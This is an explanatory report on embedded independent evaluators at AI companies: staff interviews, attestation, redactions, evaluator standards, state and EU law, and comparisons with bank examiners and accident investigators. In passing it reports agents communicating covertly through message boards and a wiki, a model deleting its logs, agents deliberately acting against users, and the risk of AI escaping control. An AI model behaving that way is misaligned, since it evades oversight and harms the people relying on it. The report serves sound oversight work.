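Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work for METR's November report on how fast Anthropic is speeding up its AI research began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, whereas the October agreement allows only narrowly defined redactions.

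The report still shows that a company can let an evaluator publish findings about unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR supported its finding of a roughly twofold speedup with a benchmark-based estimate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This self-reported figure may be far too high, but it concerns a model the public could not use. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce could not publish a comparable result.

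METR says Anthropic described its heavy redactions to METR's roughly 100-page full report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason does not clearly match the categories CNA listed for the October agreement, such as customer data and some architectural details. METR's first report under that agreement will show whether the narrower wording limits what Anthropic removes.

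OpenAI's agreements had not produced a report by early December 2026. Transluce was due to start its six weeks at the company only then, so its findings are unlikely to appear before mid-January.

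## Can company staff speak freely to evaluators, or are their answers coached?

An evaluator working inside an AI company can read what the staff wrote down, but it usually has to ask someone to learn about a test that nobody ran or a doubt that nobody recorded. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI's researchers did this during the Hugging Face investigation, when they mentioned the message boards that models had been setting up since May. These conversations help only if employees say what they know, and a company can influence what they say in several ways.

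### What coaching can mean

"Coaching" can mean preparing people for an interview, giving them agreed wording, choosing who may speak, or telling them to withhold certain facts. Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer whether her team tested a model for deception before its release. The team tested an early version but ran out of time to test the final one.

Preparation can improve an employee's answer. If she rereads her records before the interview, she will get the versions and dates right, and the evaluator should prefer that to a guess from memory. Rehearsing with a lawyer is riskier, because lawyers commonly advise witnesses to answer only the question asked. She might then say "yes, we ran that test" without mentioning the final version, and the evaluator would learn about it only by asking.

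Agreed wording tells the evaluator what the company is willing to say. "We tested the model for deception during development" is true, and a communications department could readily approve it. Hearing it from several people adds nothing to hearing it once. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the team skipped the test, and that each employee remembers correctly four times in five. If five employees independently say that the team ran it, the chance that it was skipped falls to about 1 in 2,400. If all five repeat a sentence that one of them wrote from memory, the evaluator has only one person's recollection, and the chance falls only to about 10%. If the company would have issued the same sentence whatever had happened, the chance stays at 30%.

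When a company chooses which staff an evaluator may interview, the evaluator can be misled even if every answer is honest. Suppose 20 people worked on the tests and four of them know that one test was skipped. An evaluator who interviews five of the 20 at random has a 72% chance of meeting at least one of those four. If the company offers a list of ten names that includes only one of the four, five random interviews from the list give a 50% chance. If the list includes none of them, interviewing more people from it will not help. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a company would naturally nominate senior people who explain things well, and the people who know about the skipped test may be junior engineers.

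When a company tells staff to withhold facts, the effect depends on whether they may admit to withholding them. If an engineer says she is not allowed to discuss the final version, the evaluator knows there is a gap and can ask for the records. If she falsely says she doesn't know, the evaluator may stop looking, which does more damage than a refusal. METR trains its own staff to refuse questions openly.

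### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

Companies routinely use agreed wording in written answers to evaluators, as OpenAI did in its questionnaire answers to METR about GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic did in a similar checklist in 2025. Everyone understands that such answers are the company's official position, and they are harder for the company to disown later than one employee's remark. They can still be wrong. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure on the chain of thought.

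METR also tried to check the company's checklist answers against what employees believed. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR says it asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and METR could privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one interviews. This was a good design because the employees could not repeat answers they had never read, and Anthropic did not limit METR to people the company had picked.

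METR had managed only one interview by the time it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but this is very little evidence. If one in five relevant employees would have contradicted the company, METR would miss the problem 80% of the time by interviewing one employee at random, and about 11% of the time by interviewing ten.

METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers. Sharing the answers gives any employee who knows one is wrong a chance to object, which a handful of interviews cannot do. But an employee who has read the official answer may repeat it or begin to doubt a correct memory, so an evaluator that wants both checks should hold the interviews first.

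Under its November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may consult, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, NPR reported. These terms do not specify what employees should say.

The rule about employees who approach Apollo may keep more information from it than the approved-contact list does. Involving OpenAI would almost certainly reveal that an employee had come forward, and probably which one. Employees who know this may decide to say nothing about a problem that worries them, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. An evaluator can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but this doesn't help if it has never heard of the problem and doesn't know the employee who could describe it.

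A list also has advantages. Six outsiders who could question anyone would interrupt a lot of work and learn secrets unrelated to their task. Employees on the list also have explicit permission to talk, which helps at a company where, according to the dismissed researchers, nobody knew what was allowed. The rule is also clear for employees who are not on the list, but it is to stay away from the evaluators.

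Transluce's access to staff is harder to judge. Transluce lists the models, tests, transcripts and safety documents it can examine at OpenAI, but does not mention interviews. In its announcement, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI promises Transluce "researchers who can provide context". Mother Jones reported that OpenAI must approve these researchers in advance. Researchers who can explain how a test works will help Transluce judge its quality, but they may be less helpful if Transluce wants to know which tests OpenAI considered and dropped.

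Anthropic has gone furthest towards open conversation. In October it told staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, except for certain restricted categories. Employees unsure whether to answer a question can apply a standard they already use every day. Because the restricted categories are public, METR can also tell when a refusal falls outside them.

The comparison with colleagues is imperfect, since people may admit to a colleague that they rushed a test because the colleague will not publish it. The instruction also shows only what Anthropic wants its staff to do, and staff may not follow it. METR could provide better evidence by reporting how many employees it spoke to and how often they declined to answer.

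*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at the think tank GovAI and elsewhere, includes access to staff, systems and documents in what it calls employee-like access. It argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Staff are often the best source on this because they know whether people follow the written policies.

### A message that the communications team reviewed

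Companies sometimes review what outsiders with privileged access write about that access. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models for a study of scheming. In an online comment, he thanked Anthropic and recommended that other companies make similar arrangements. He noted at the end that Anthropic's communications team had reviewed the comment.

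Greenblatt was the outsider, not an employee coached by the company before an interview. Nothing indicates that the team changed his comment or that he did not mean it. His other statements suggest he had some freedom. He wrote that he was not obliged to avoid disparaging Anthropic, and he published the confidentiality section of his contract after the communications team agreed.

But readers cannot tell whether the team would have accepted a critical message as easily. Another participant in the discussion objected that researchers who want access to a company's models may criticise it less, and Greenblatt agreed that this was a general concern. His note about the review lets readers discount the praise if they think they should. An employee who gives an evaluator an approved answer could likewise say that it was approved.

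### Has a company scripted its staff's answers?

There appears to be no public account of an AI company scripting its staff's answers to evaluators. The concern rests on the companies' incentives and their power to choose which staff speak to them.

The little evidence about actual conversations is fairly encouraging, because it includes two disclosures that a communications department probably wouldn't have scripted. The OpenAI researchers who mentioned the message boards volunteered a fact that made the incident look worse. Anthropic privately admitted to METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems.

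This evidence does not rule out scripting elsewhere. An evaluator's contract might prevent it from disclosing its suspicions, and an employee who revealed a script would risk being fired for leaking. Scripting has happened in other industries. In 2006, BusinessWeek reported that some Chinese factories gave workers scripts for answering auditors who worked for Western brands. Those factories could lose orders if they failed an audit. AI companies have less at stake in a single evaluation, because in most places they can release a model whatever the evaluator concludes. But a damaging report could still embarrass a company before a launch or a share sale, and many of its employees own shares.

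An evaluator can look for signs of scripting. If several employees use the same unusual phrase, someone may have given it to them, although people who work together also pick up each other's language. Asking for details that no script would cover, such as who noticed a problem and what they did that afternoon, gives better evidence. So does asking employees directly whether anyone prepared them, and the evaluator can include their answers in the report.

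### An engineer mentions a skipped test

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example tells an evaluator, without being asked, that her team skipped the deception test on the final version of the model. What happens next depends on where she works and which evaluator she tells. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

| Question | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
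|---|---|---|
| May she discuss it with the evaluator? | Yes, if she is an approved contact. If not, Apollo must involve OpenAI first. | Yes, unless the details fall into a restricted category. |
| Where can the evaluator check her account? | In records that cover the agreed claims, models and periods | In most of the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use |
| May the evaluator publish the fact? | Only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Yes, subject to narrowly defined redactions |
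| What can the evaluator do if the company objects? | Say that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how this limits its conclusions | Dispute the redaction in public |

At OpenAI, Apollo would first look for independent proof that the team skipped the deception test. This is difficult because a skipped test leaves no results, and an empty folder might just mean that the results are in a folder Apollo cannot open. Apollo would need something like a test plan that lists the deception test and a complete record of the tests the team ran on the final version.

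Those records may fall outside Apollo's assignment. On December 4, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo might be unable to check what even an approved employee says about tests on a finished model.

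Without proof, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI could confirm that the team skipped the test, which would be stronger evidence than the engineer's remark. It could also offer a less embarrassing statement, such as that it tested the model for deception "at an appropriate stage of development". Apollo would then be back to using agreed wording, even though the engineer had spoken freely. Apollo could refuse that wording, but then it could not publish what the engineer had said.

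If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers, but how much they learned would depend on how precisely Apollo could describe the statement it had asked for. "OpenAI declined to confirm whether it ran a planned deception test on the final model" would be a serious warning, but readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined one attestation about its evaluations." Meinke's complaint at least suggests that Apollo is willing to criticise OpenAI while the pilot is still going on.

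At Anthropic, METR could search for the test plan and the results, read what the team had written at the time, and ask the engineer's colleagues. METR would probably want nearly as much proof as Apollo, because a careful evaluator would not accuse a company of skipping a test on one person's word. But METR would decide when it had enough proof. Anthropic could remove a restricted detail, such as how the test worked, but it could not veto the finding that its staff had skipped the test. If the engineer told SecureBio instead, SecureBio would need Anthropic's approval to publish.

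The engineer also has to consider whether she is protected if she speaks. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation, and asks them to use the channels it lists. On an accompanying page, it names managers, the legal and compliance teams and an anonymous line among the options, and says employees have the right to report to government agencies. If she reported the skipped test to a manager or to California's attorney general, she could point to this written promise. A casual remark to an evaluator looks less like a formal report, so she would be unwise to assume the promise covers it.

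This gives her a reason to report the problem internally as well. An internal report would also create a dated record, which could later help an evaluator with access to such reports establish the fact independently. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any whistleblowing had occurred concerning its sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage. The question is useful, but the evaluator has to rely on the company to answer it correctly.

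### The case for requiring an attestation

OpenAI's rules for embedded evaluators include a protocol on employee discussions and attestation. The company says the rules are meant to balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight, and the independence and integrity of the assessments, and that it wrote them with input from the evaluators. It also told NPR that evaluators have a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally.

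A more specific argument for the rule is that the engineer may be mistaken. Another team might have run the deception test on the final version without telling her, and Apollo would then mislead its readers by publishing her remark as fact. Asking the company first lets it correct such errors, much as a newspaper asks for comment before it prints an accusation.

The rule may also make conversations easier, because an engineer can think aloud or admit she is unsure if she knows that her words will not appear in a report on their own. Without the rule, she might ask a lawyer to check every sentence, and the evaluator would get agreed wording from the start. Apollo can still use what she says to decide which records to request.

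These arguments justify checking a remark before publishing it, but they don't justify withholding it when the company neither confirms nor disproves it. A newspaper can print an accusation that a company declined to discuss, if it has good grounds and says how certain it is. Apollo can do this only if its grounds include proof that does not depend on the conversation. If a finding rested only on what several employees separately told Apollo, OpenAI could prevent its publication by refusing to confirm it, even if none of the employees had any reason to lie.

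OpenAI could also use attestation selectively, quickly confirming facts that make it look careful and declining to confirm the rest. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but an outsider would find it hard to tell why it had declined a particular attestation. If Apollo reported how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined and how long each answer took, readers could at least see whether refusals were rare.

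### How auditors and bank examiners use interviews

Financial auditors and bank examiners have dealt with these problems for much longer than AI evaluators have. They talk to employees constantly but do not rely on them to be candid.

Under US auditing standards, asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control works. If a manager says that two people approve every large payment, the auditor picks some of those payments and looks for both approvals. The auditor may also ask several people the same question, including some outside the finance department, and look into any disagreement. The New York Stock Exchange requires a listed company's audit committee to meet the auditor separately from management, so that the auditor can raise problems without managers in the room.

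At the end of the audit, managers must confirm important facts in writing. This resembles OpenAI's attestation, with two differences. The written statement adds to the auditor's other evidence and does not determine whether the auditor may use what employees said. And if managers refuse to sign, the auditor cannot give the company an unqualified opinion, so a refusal automatically has a public consequence. If OpenAI refused, the consequences would depend on what Apollo wrote and whether anyone noticed.

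The law also discourages managers from coaching people to deceive an auditor. Directors and officers of a publicly traded company may not make materially misleading statements to its auditor. Neither they nor people acting under their direction may coerce or manipulate the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading.

Bank examiners have stronger powers because they work for the government. In the United States, an examiner of a national bank can question its officers and agents under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years in prison. Federal law also protects bank employees from retaliation for telling a regulator about a possible violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety. An engineer who reported a skipped safety test to such an examiner would be much better protected than one who reported it to Apollo or METR.

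AI companies could easily adopt private meetings between staff and evaluators. Anthropic already allowed them in 2025, and they need not pose much risk to a company, since evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements. But private meetings solve only part of the problem if the company chooses who attends. Evaluators would also need to choose some of the staff themselves, perhaps at random from everyone who worked on a model's tests.

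Checking staff's answers against other evidence also works well in AI evaluation, though less well than in financial auditing. An auditor can ask a bank how much money a company has in its account. An AI evaluator rarely has an outside source like that, because the company produces the test plans, the results and the messages between staff. The evaluator can still compare records that different teams made for different purposes, as the Hugging Face investigators did with messages and transcripts. Falsifying several sets of records consistently is harder than giving one misleading answer.

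Bank examiners' way of working transfers less well to AI evaluators because examiners report to a regulator and generally keep their findings confidential. A bank employee can speak to them without worrying that the remark will appear in the press. The public mostly doesn't learn what examiners find, and relies on the regulator to act. An evaluator like METR can't make a company fix anything, so it has an effect mainly by publishing. Some restriction on publishing employees' words is therefore more defensible for an evaluator than it first seems from the comparison with banks, but it also removes more of the evaluator's influence than it would of an examiner's.

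Penalties are the hardest remedy to copy because the rules on misleading auditors apply to financial audits, and those on obstructing examiners apply to government examinations. California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This might cover lying to an evaluator about a skipped deception test, if the test concerned a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. It would be much harder to apply to a company that, without lying, sent the evaluator to staff who did not know about the test.

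## Which rules could replace private bargaining?

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, but SecureBio, which is also evaluating Anthropic, needs its approval. Anthropic set each evaluator's terms and could change them. In September 2026, before METR's new access began, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have there.

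Evaluators can reduce their dependence on private bargaining by agreeing on minimum terms. Legislators can go further and give evaluators rights that a company cannot take away.

### What evaluators ask for

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for the industry group's launch in San Diego, promised a new standard for independent evaluations, which the forum called AEF-1. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and openness. METR contributed to it, according to its *Careers* page. The 20-business-day guideline that SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model fell far short of comes from AEF-1.

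A shared minimum matters because evaluators compete for access. If four organisations refuse to let a company approve what they publish, the company can invite a fifth that accepts. The minimum works only if no competent evaluator will go below it, or if the public gives less weight to work done on worse terms. AEF-1 has not had that effect yet. Even METR accepted OpenAI's right to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

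The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on September 18, six days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators. It had more than 100 signatories at first. Reuters reported that by October more than 200 researchers had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories want every leading AI company to let embedded evaluators examine serious incidents and the company's practices, as well as its models.

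METR made its own proposal on October 14, a day before Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access. The table compares it with the letter.

| Issue | Open letter | METR's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Evaluators disclose their methods, their access and the broader terms of their work. | Evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. |
| Publication | Evaluators keep full editorial control and may report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. | Assessments appear promptly. |
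| Retaliation | Evaluators get protection from retaliation. | Employees can speak to evaluators in private, which makes it harder to punish them for their answers. |

METR's agreement with Anthropic probably gives METR "full editorial control" if that means control over findings, opinions and wording, but not if it means that the evaluator alone decides what appears. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. In its own proposal, METR assumes that companies will redact some facts and asks for openness about the redactions. That is more realistic than demanding sole control, because no company is likely to let outsiders decide alone which of its trade secrets to publish. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI doesn't provide full editorial control under either definition, because it excludes all results about internal-only models.

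The signatories also say an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. This would probably rule out Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's owner, Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell Claude to large organisations. A damaging report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales.

Retaliation is the hardest of these problems to solve by agreement. A company that dislikes a report can usually retaliate without suing, by saying that it now wants different expertise and inviting another evaluator. An agreement could prevent this by guaranteeing the evaluator access for a fixed period, such as two years, whatever it publishes. The company could still decline to renew the agreement, but by then other companies and the public would have had time to read the reports.

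OpenAI accepted some of these demands in September. It said companies and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, evaluators should control their findings, and companies should be able to protect sensitive information. Agreeing on scope in advance stops a company from reducing access once the evaluator finds something. But it may also leave the evaluator with no right to investigate a problem nobody foresaw, such as the German wiki that OpenAI's agents were using to share tips.

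Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes instead that the developer make specific safety claims and that the evaluator try to verify or falsify each one and report publicly. The evaluator can then publish a clear verdict on each claim even if some of the evidence stays secret, but the developer can avoid making a claim it expects to fail. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Evaluators' rights to see and publish information do not solve that problem by themselves.

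### What the law gives an evaluator

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that poor access for evaluators could undermine the aims of the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws depend on companies and governments knowing how dangerous a model is, but they differ greatly in how much they help outsiders find out.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving evaluators a right to publish. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic" risks, such as loss of control or help with chemical weapons. They may skip the test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Evaluators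 should get adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but it barely defines adequate access, so evaluators still have to negotiate for it.

After a model's release, signatories also have to give some independent evaluators free access to it. They promise not to sue these evaluators for testing it and publishing the results in good faith. A company may ask them to delay publication, normally by no more than 30 business days. If an evaluator found that a released model deleted log entries in 4 of 50 runs, it could expect to publish within about six weeks. OpenAI's 2025 publication clause sets no time limit.

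The evaluator has less protection before release. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that includes any available reports by outside evaluators. The code also says evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but only within existing confidentiality obligations, which are usually set by a contract the company wrote.

The AI Act allows the European Commission to compel access to a model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Those experts would not need the company's invitation, but they would have to protect its trade secrets and would report to the Commission instead of the public.

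California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could comply by saying that none were.

Even this modest duty makes it riskier for a developer to end an evaluation quietly. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model deletes its logs, and the developer then ends the evaluation. If the developer later reported that no outsider had been involved, it might break the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer could still mention the evaluator without revealing what the evaluator found.

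SB 53 also has a useful rule on redactions. Before publishing a document, a developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule covers only the developer's documents, but legislators could easily extend it to evaluators' reports.

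New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's. It adds an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, but doesn't give outside evaluators a right to enter a company.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Auditors cannot check compliance without seeing internal records, so the law will probably give some outsiders access that evaluators now have to request as a favour. But the developer hires the auditor, and compliance auditors usually check only whether the company followed existing rules and its own promises. A developer that never promised anything about log deletion might pass the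 audit while its model deletes logs. The audits will also be less useful to readers if the summaries lack detail.

| Rule | May the evaluator see internal material? | May it speak to the authorities? | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (signatories only) | Yes, to an "adequate" extent | Its reports can reach the AI Office through the company. | After release, normally within 30 business days. Before release, the contract decides. |
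| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission appoints it | Yes, it reports to the Commission. | It gains no right to publish. |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | They give it no right of access. | They give it no new protection. | The developer discloses the evaluator's involvement. |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Yes, as far as the audit requires | Through the audit | The developer publishes a summary. |

EU whistleblower rules give the staff of a company's contractors and suppliers some further protection if they report breaches of the AI Act.

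Congress had not passed any of the main federal bills by early December 2026. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) praised one of them, the FRONTIER Act, because it would have outside experts judge whether a safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. That is harder to judge, and more useful to know, than whether a company kept its promises. The article also predicted that the act would create a market for independent verification, which could attract more skilled people to the field.

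If developers choose the verifiers in such a market, strict verifiers may lose business to lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A regulator could prevent this competition for leniency by collecting fees from the developers and assigning the verifiers itself.

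Two other proposals would rely more on the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that is stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and would override significant parts of state law. Depending on its wording, such a law could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

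### A one-page accord and an unpublished framework

For now the US government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no rules for the reviews, so a company could arguably keep its pledge by letting a single evaluator run one narrow test and publish nothing.

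The government has been secretive about its own reviews too. A June 2 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which federal agencies review advanced models. On September 9, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

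The government may have good reasons to keep particular test results secret, especially those about weapons or hacking. Those reasons hardly apply to the rules of the process, such as how long agencies have a model and what happens if they find a danger. Unless the rules are public, a customer who hears that the government has reviewed a model cannot tell whether to be reassured.

### Bank examiners

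Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company argues that a big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put people inside to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

The largest difference between bank examiners and METR is legal power. A bank cannot choose its examiners, withhold records from them or end their access after a bad report. Regulators can also order the bank to change its practices. METR has none of these powers over Anthropic, but it can publish findings. Bank examinations are confidential, and a bank may not even reveal its own rating. The public usually learns of a problem only if the regulator issues a formal order.

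The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the harm this secrecy can do. The Federal Reserve revealed in a later review that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Depositors did not know about the findings, and neither did anyone who might have pressed the regulator to act faster.

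Bank examiners have a special reason for secrecy, because news that a bank is weak can make depositors withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. AI has no close equivalent. A report that a model deletes its logs may lower the developer's share price, but it doesn't make the model's behavior worse. AI examiners could therefore publish much more than bank examiners do, except for details that would help an attacker or a rival.

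Staffing would be difficult. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. He thought METR's six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. At $500,000 per examiner, thirty examiners at each of five companies would cost $75 million a year, about what METR raised in six months. Raising that money would probably be easier than finding 150 people who understand the work and would rather examine AI companies than join them.

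Examiners can also become too friendly with the people they examine. US regulators periodically replace the lead examiner at a large bank, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they oversaw. Gyges quotes METR as acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Applying those rules immediately might leave almost nobody qualified to do the work, but a law could phase them in as the field grows.

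### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It decides which questions to ask, can subpoena evidence, and publishes the facts, the probable cause and its recommendations. In an aircraft investigation, the manufacturer and the airline help gather facts but do not write the analysis, and the board controls what they may reveal while the investigation continues. In 2024, Boeing gave journalists non-public information about the investigation of a door panel that blew off one of its aircraft, so the board cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI decided what the investigators could reveal.

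US law also lets the board publish a trade secret if this is needed to protect health and safety, but the board must normally notify the company first and let it comment. The company can therefore argue for secrecy, but the board decides. The board may not release the sound from cockpit recordings, because pilots might speak less freely if the public could hear them, but it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. AI investigators could treat a model's chain of thought similarly, quoting every passage that matters to the cause and keeping the rest private. OpenAI instead limited the Hugging Face investigators to thirty quotations.

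METR's proposal of July 2026 has much in common with this model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would show more directly what caused it.

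METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month and takes a year or more to finish its investigation. An AI company may replace a model several times in a year, so an early report would probably be more useful than the final one.

The next table considers what each system might have changed in the Hugging Face case.

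| | Bank-style examiners | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| When they would have become involved | Before the attack. They might have learned in late May that agents were communicating without permission. | After the attack |
| What they could have done | Ordered OpenAI to stop the agents or improve its monitoring | Demanded records from May onwards and asked why nobody had acted sooner |
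| What the public would have learned | Perhaps nothing, if OpenAI obeyed | The facts, the probable cause and recommended fixes |
| Main cost | A permanent skilled staff, and findings that stay secret | Delay, and no power to enforce the recommendations |

An investigator cannot prevent the first disaster, and a careful report afterwards has little value if an AI system has permanently escaped human control. That is an argument for examiners. But aviation investigators also learn from near misses, and AI has had many. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Public reports on the worst of these could help every developer, while an examiner's private findings might help only the developer examined.

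A government could combine the two, with resident examiners who report privately and investigators who must publish. The examiners and investigators should probably belong to separate bodies, because an examiner who overlooked a warning has a reason to keep it out of the report. In transport, the NTSB can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, because the NTSB is not part of it. The FAA doesn't have to adopt the NTSB's recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must respond to them within 90 days, so the public can see which ones were rejected.

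### Would companies write less down?

Compulsory publication could make company records worse. An engineer who expects strangers to read a note about a model's faults may soften it or raise the matter in a phone call instead.

Suppose a company's staff write down 100 safety concerns a year. Evaluators see all of them and may publish ten. A new law then makes the company publish every written concern, and staff respond by writing 70% fewer. The public now sees 30 concerns instead of ten, but the company's safety work gets worse because evaluators and managers see 30 instead of 100.

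This is a strong argument against publishing everything, but it applies to some records less than others. AI agents generate transcripts automatically, and developers use them to find faults and train better models. A duty to keep these transcripts would give staff little chance to keep evidence off the record. The duty would work less well for private doubts, which an engineer could choose not to write down.

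Aviation has rules that protect that kind of information. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from pilots and other aviation workers, removed identifying details, and published the results. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the FAA. The law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear them. An AI law could similarly require test results and investigators' findings to be published while keeping engineers' notes confidential. If it also kept investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits, people harmed by a model would have to prove their case without them.

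### Would the minimum become the maximum?

Some of the best access so far has come from companies that volunteered it. If a law or industry standard sets a minimum, companies that now give more may cut back to that minimum and advertise that they comply.

OpenAI's November agreements are some evidence for this worry. They fell short of Altman's pledge, but thezvi thought they plausibly fulfilled the White House accord. The accord gave OpenAI a promise that was easier to keep than Altman's, although OpenAI might have narrowed access even without the accord.

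A minimum evaluation time could help most evaluators even if companies treated it as a maximum, because most evaluators get so little time now. Suppose eight evaluations last five days each and two last 40 days each. If all ten lasted 20 days instead, the total would rise from 120 days to 200. But the two long evaluations would be cut in half, and they might have been the only ones long enough to find a well-hidden fault. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether most dangerous faults take 10 days of work to find or 30.

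Cotra raises the related concern that talk of auditing AI companies may put "the cart before the horse". Companies do not usually make structured claims about safety that an auditor could check. A standard written now, before the field has settled on its methods, might require every evaluator to run tests that soon become useless.

Uncertainty about which tests work is a good reason not to put particular tests into law. It matters less for rules about evaluators' rights, since private interviews and a deadline for company review would be useful whichever tests turn out to work. Legislators could set those rights now and let evaluators choose their own methods.

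Graded standards would also give companies a reason to exceed the minimum. AVERI, an auditing organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has defined four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research. If companies had to publish each evaluation's level, a company that offered only the minimum access could not present this as comparable to the access METR has at Anthropic. The levels would have to cover publication rights as well as access, or a company could earn the top level by giving an evaluator full access but barring it from publishing anything.
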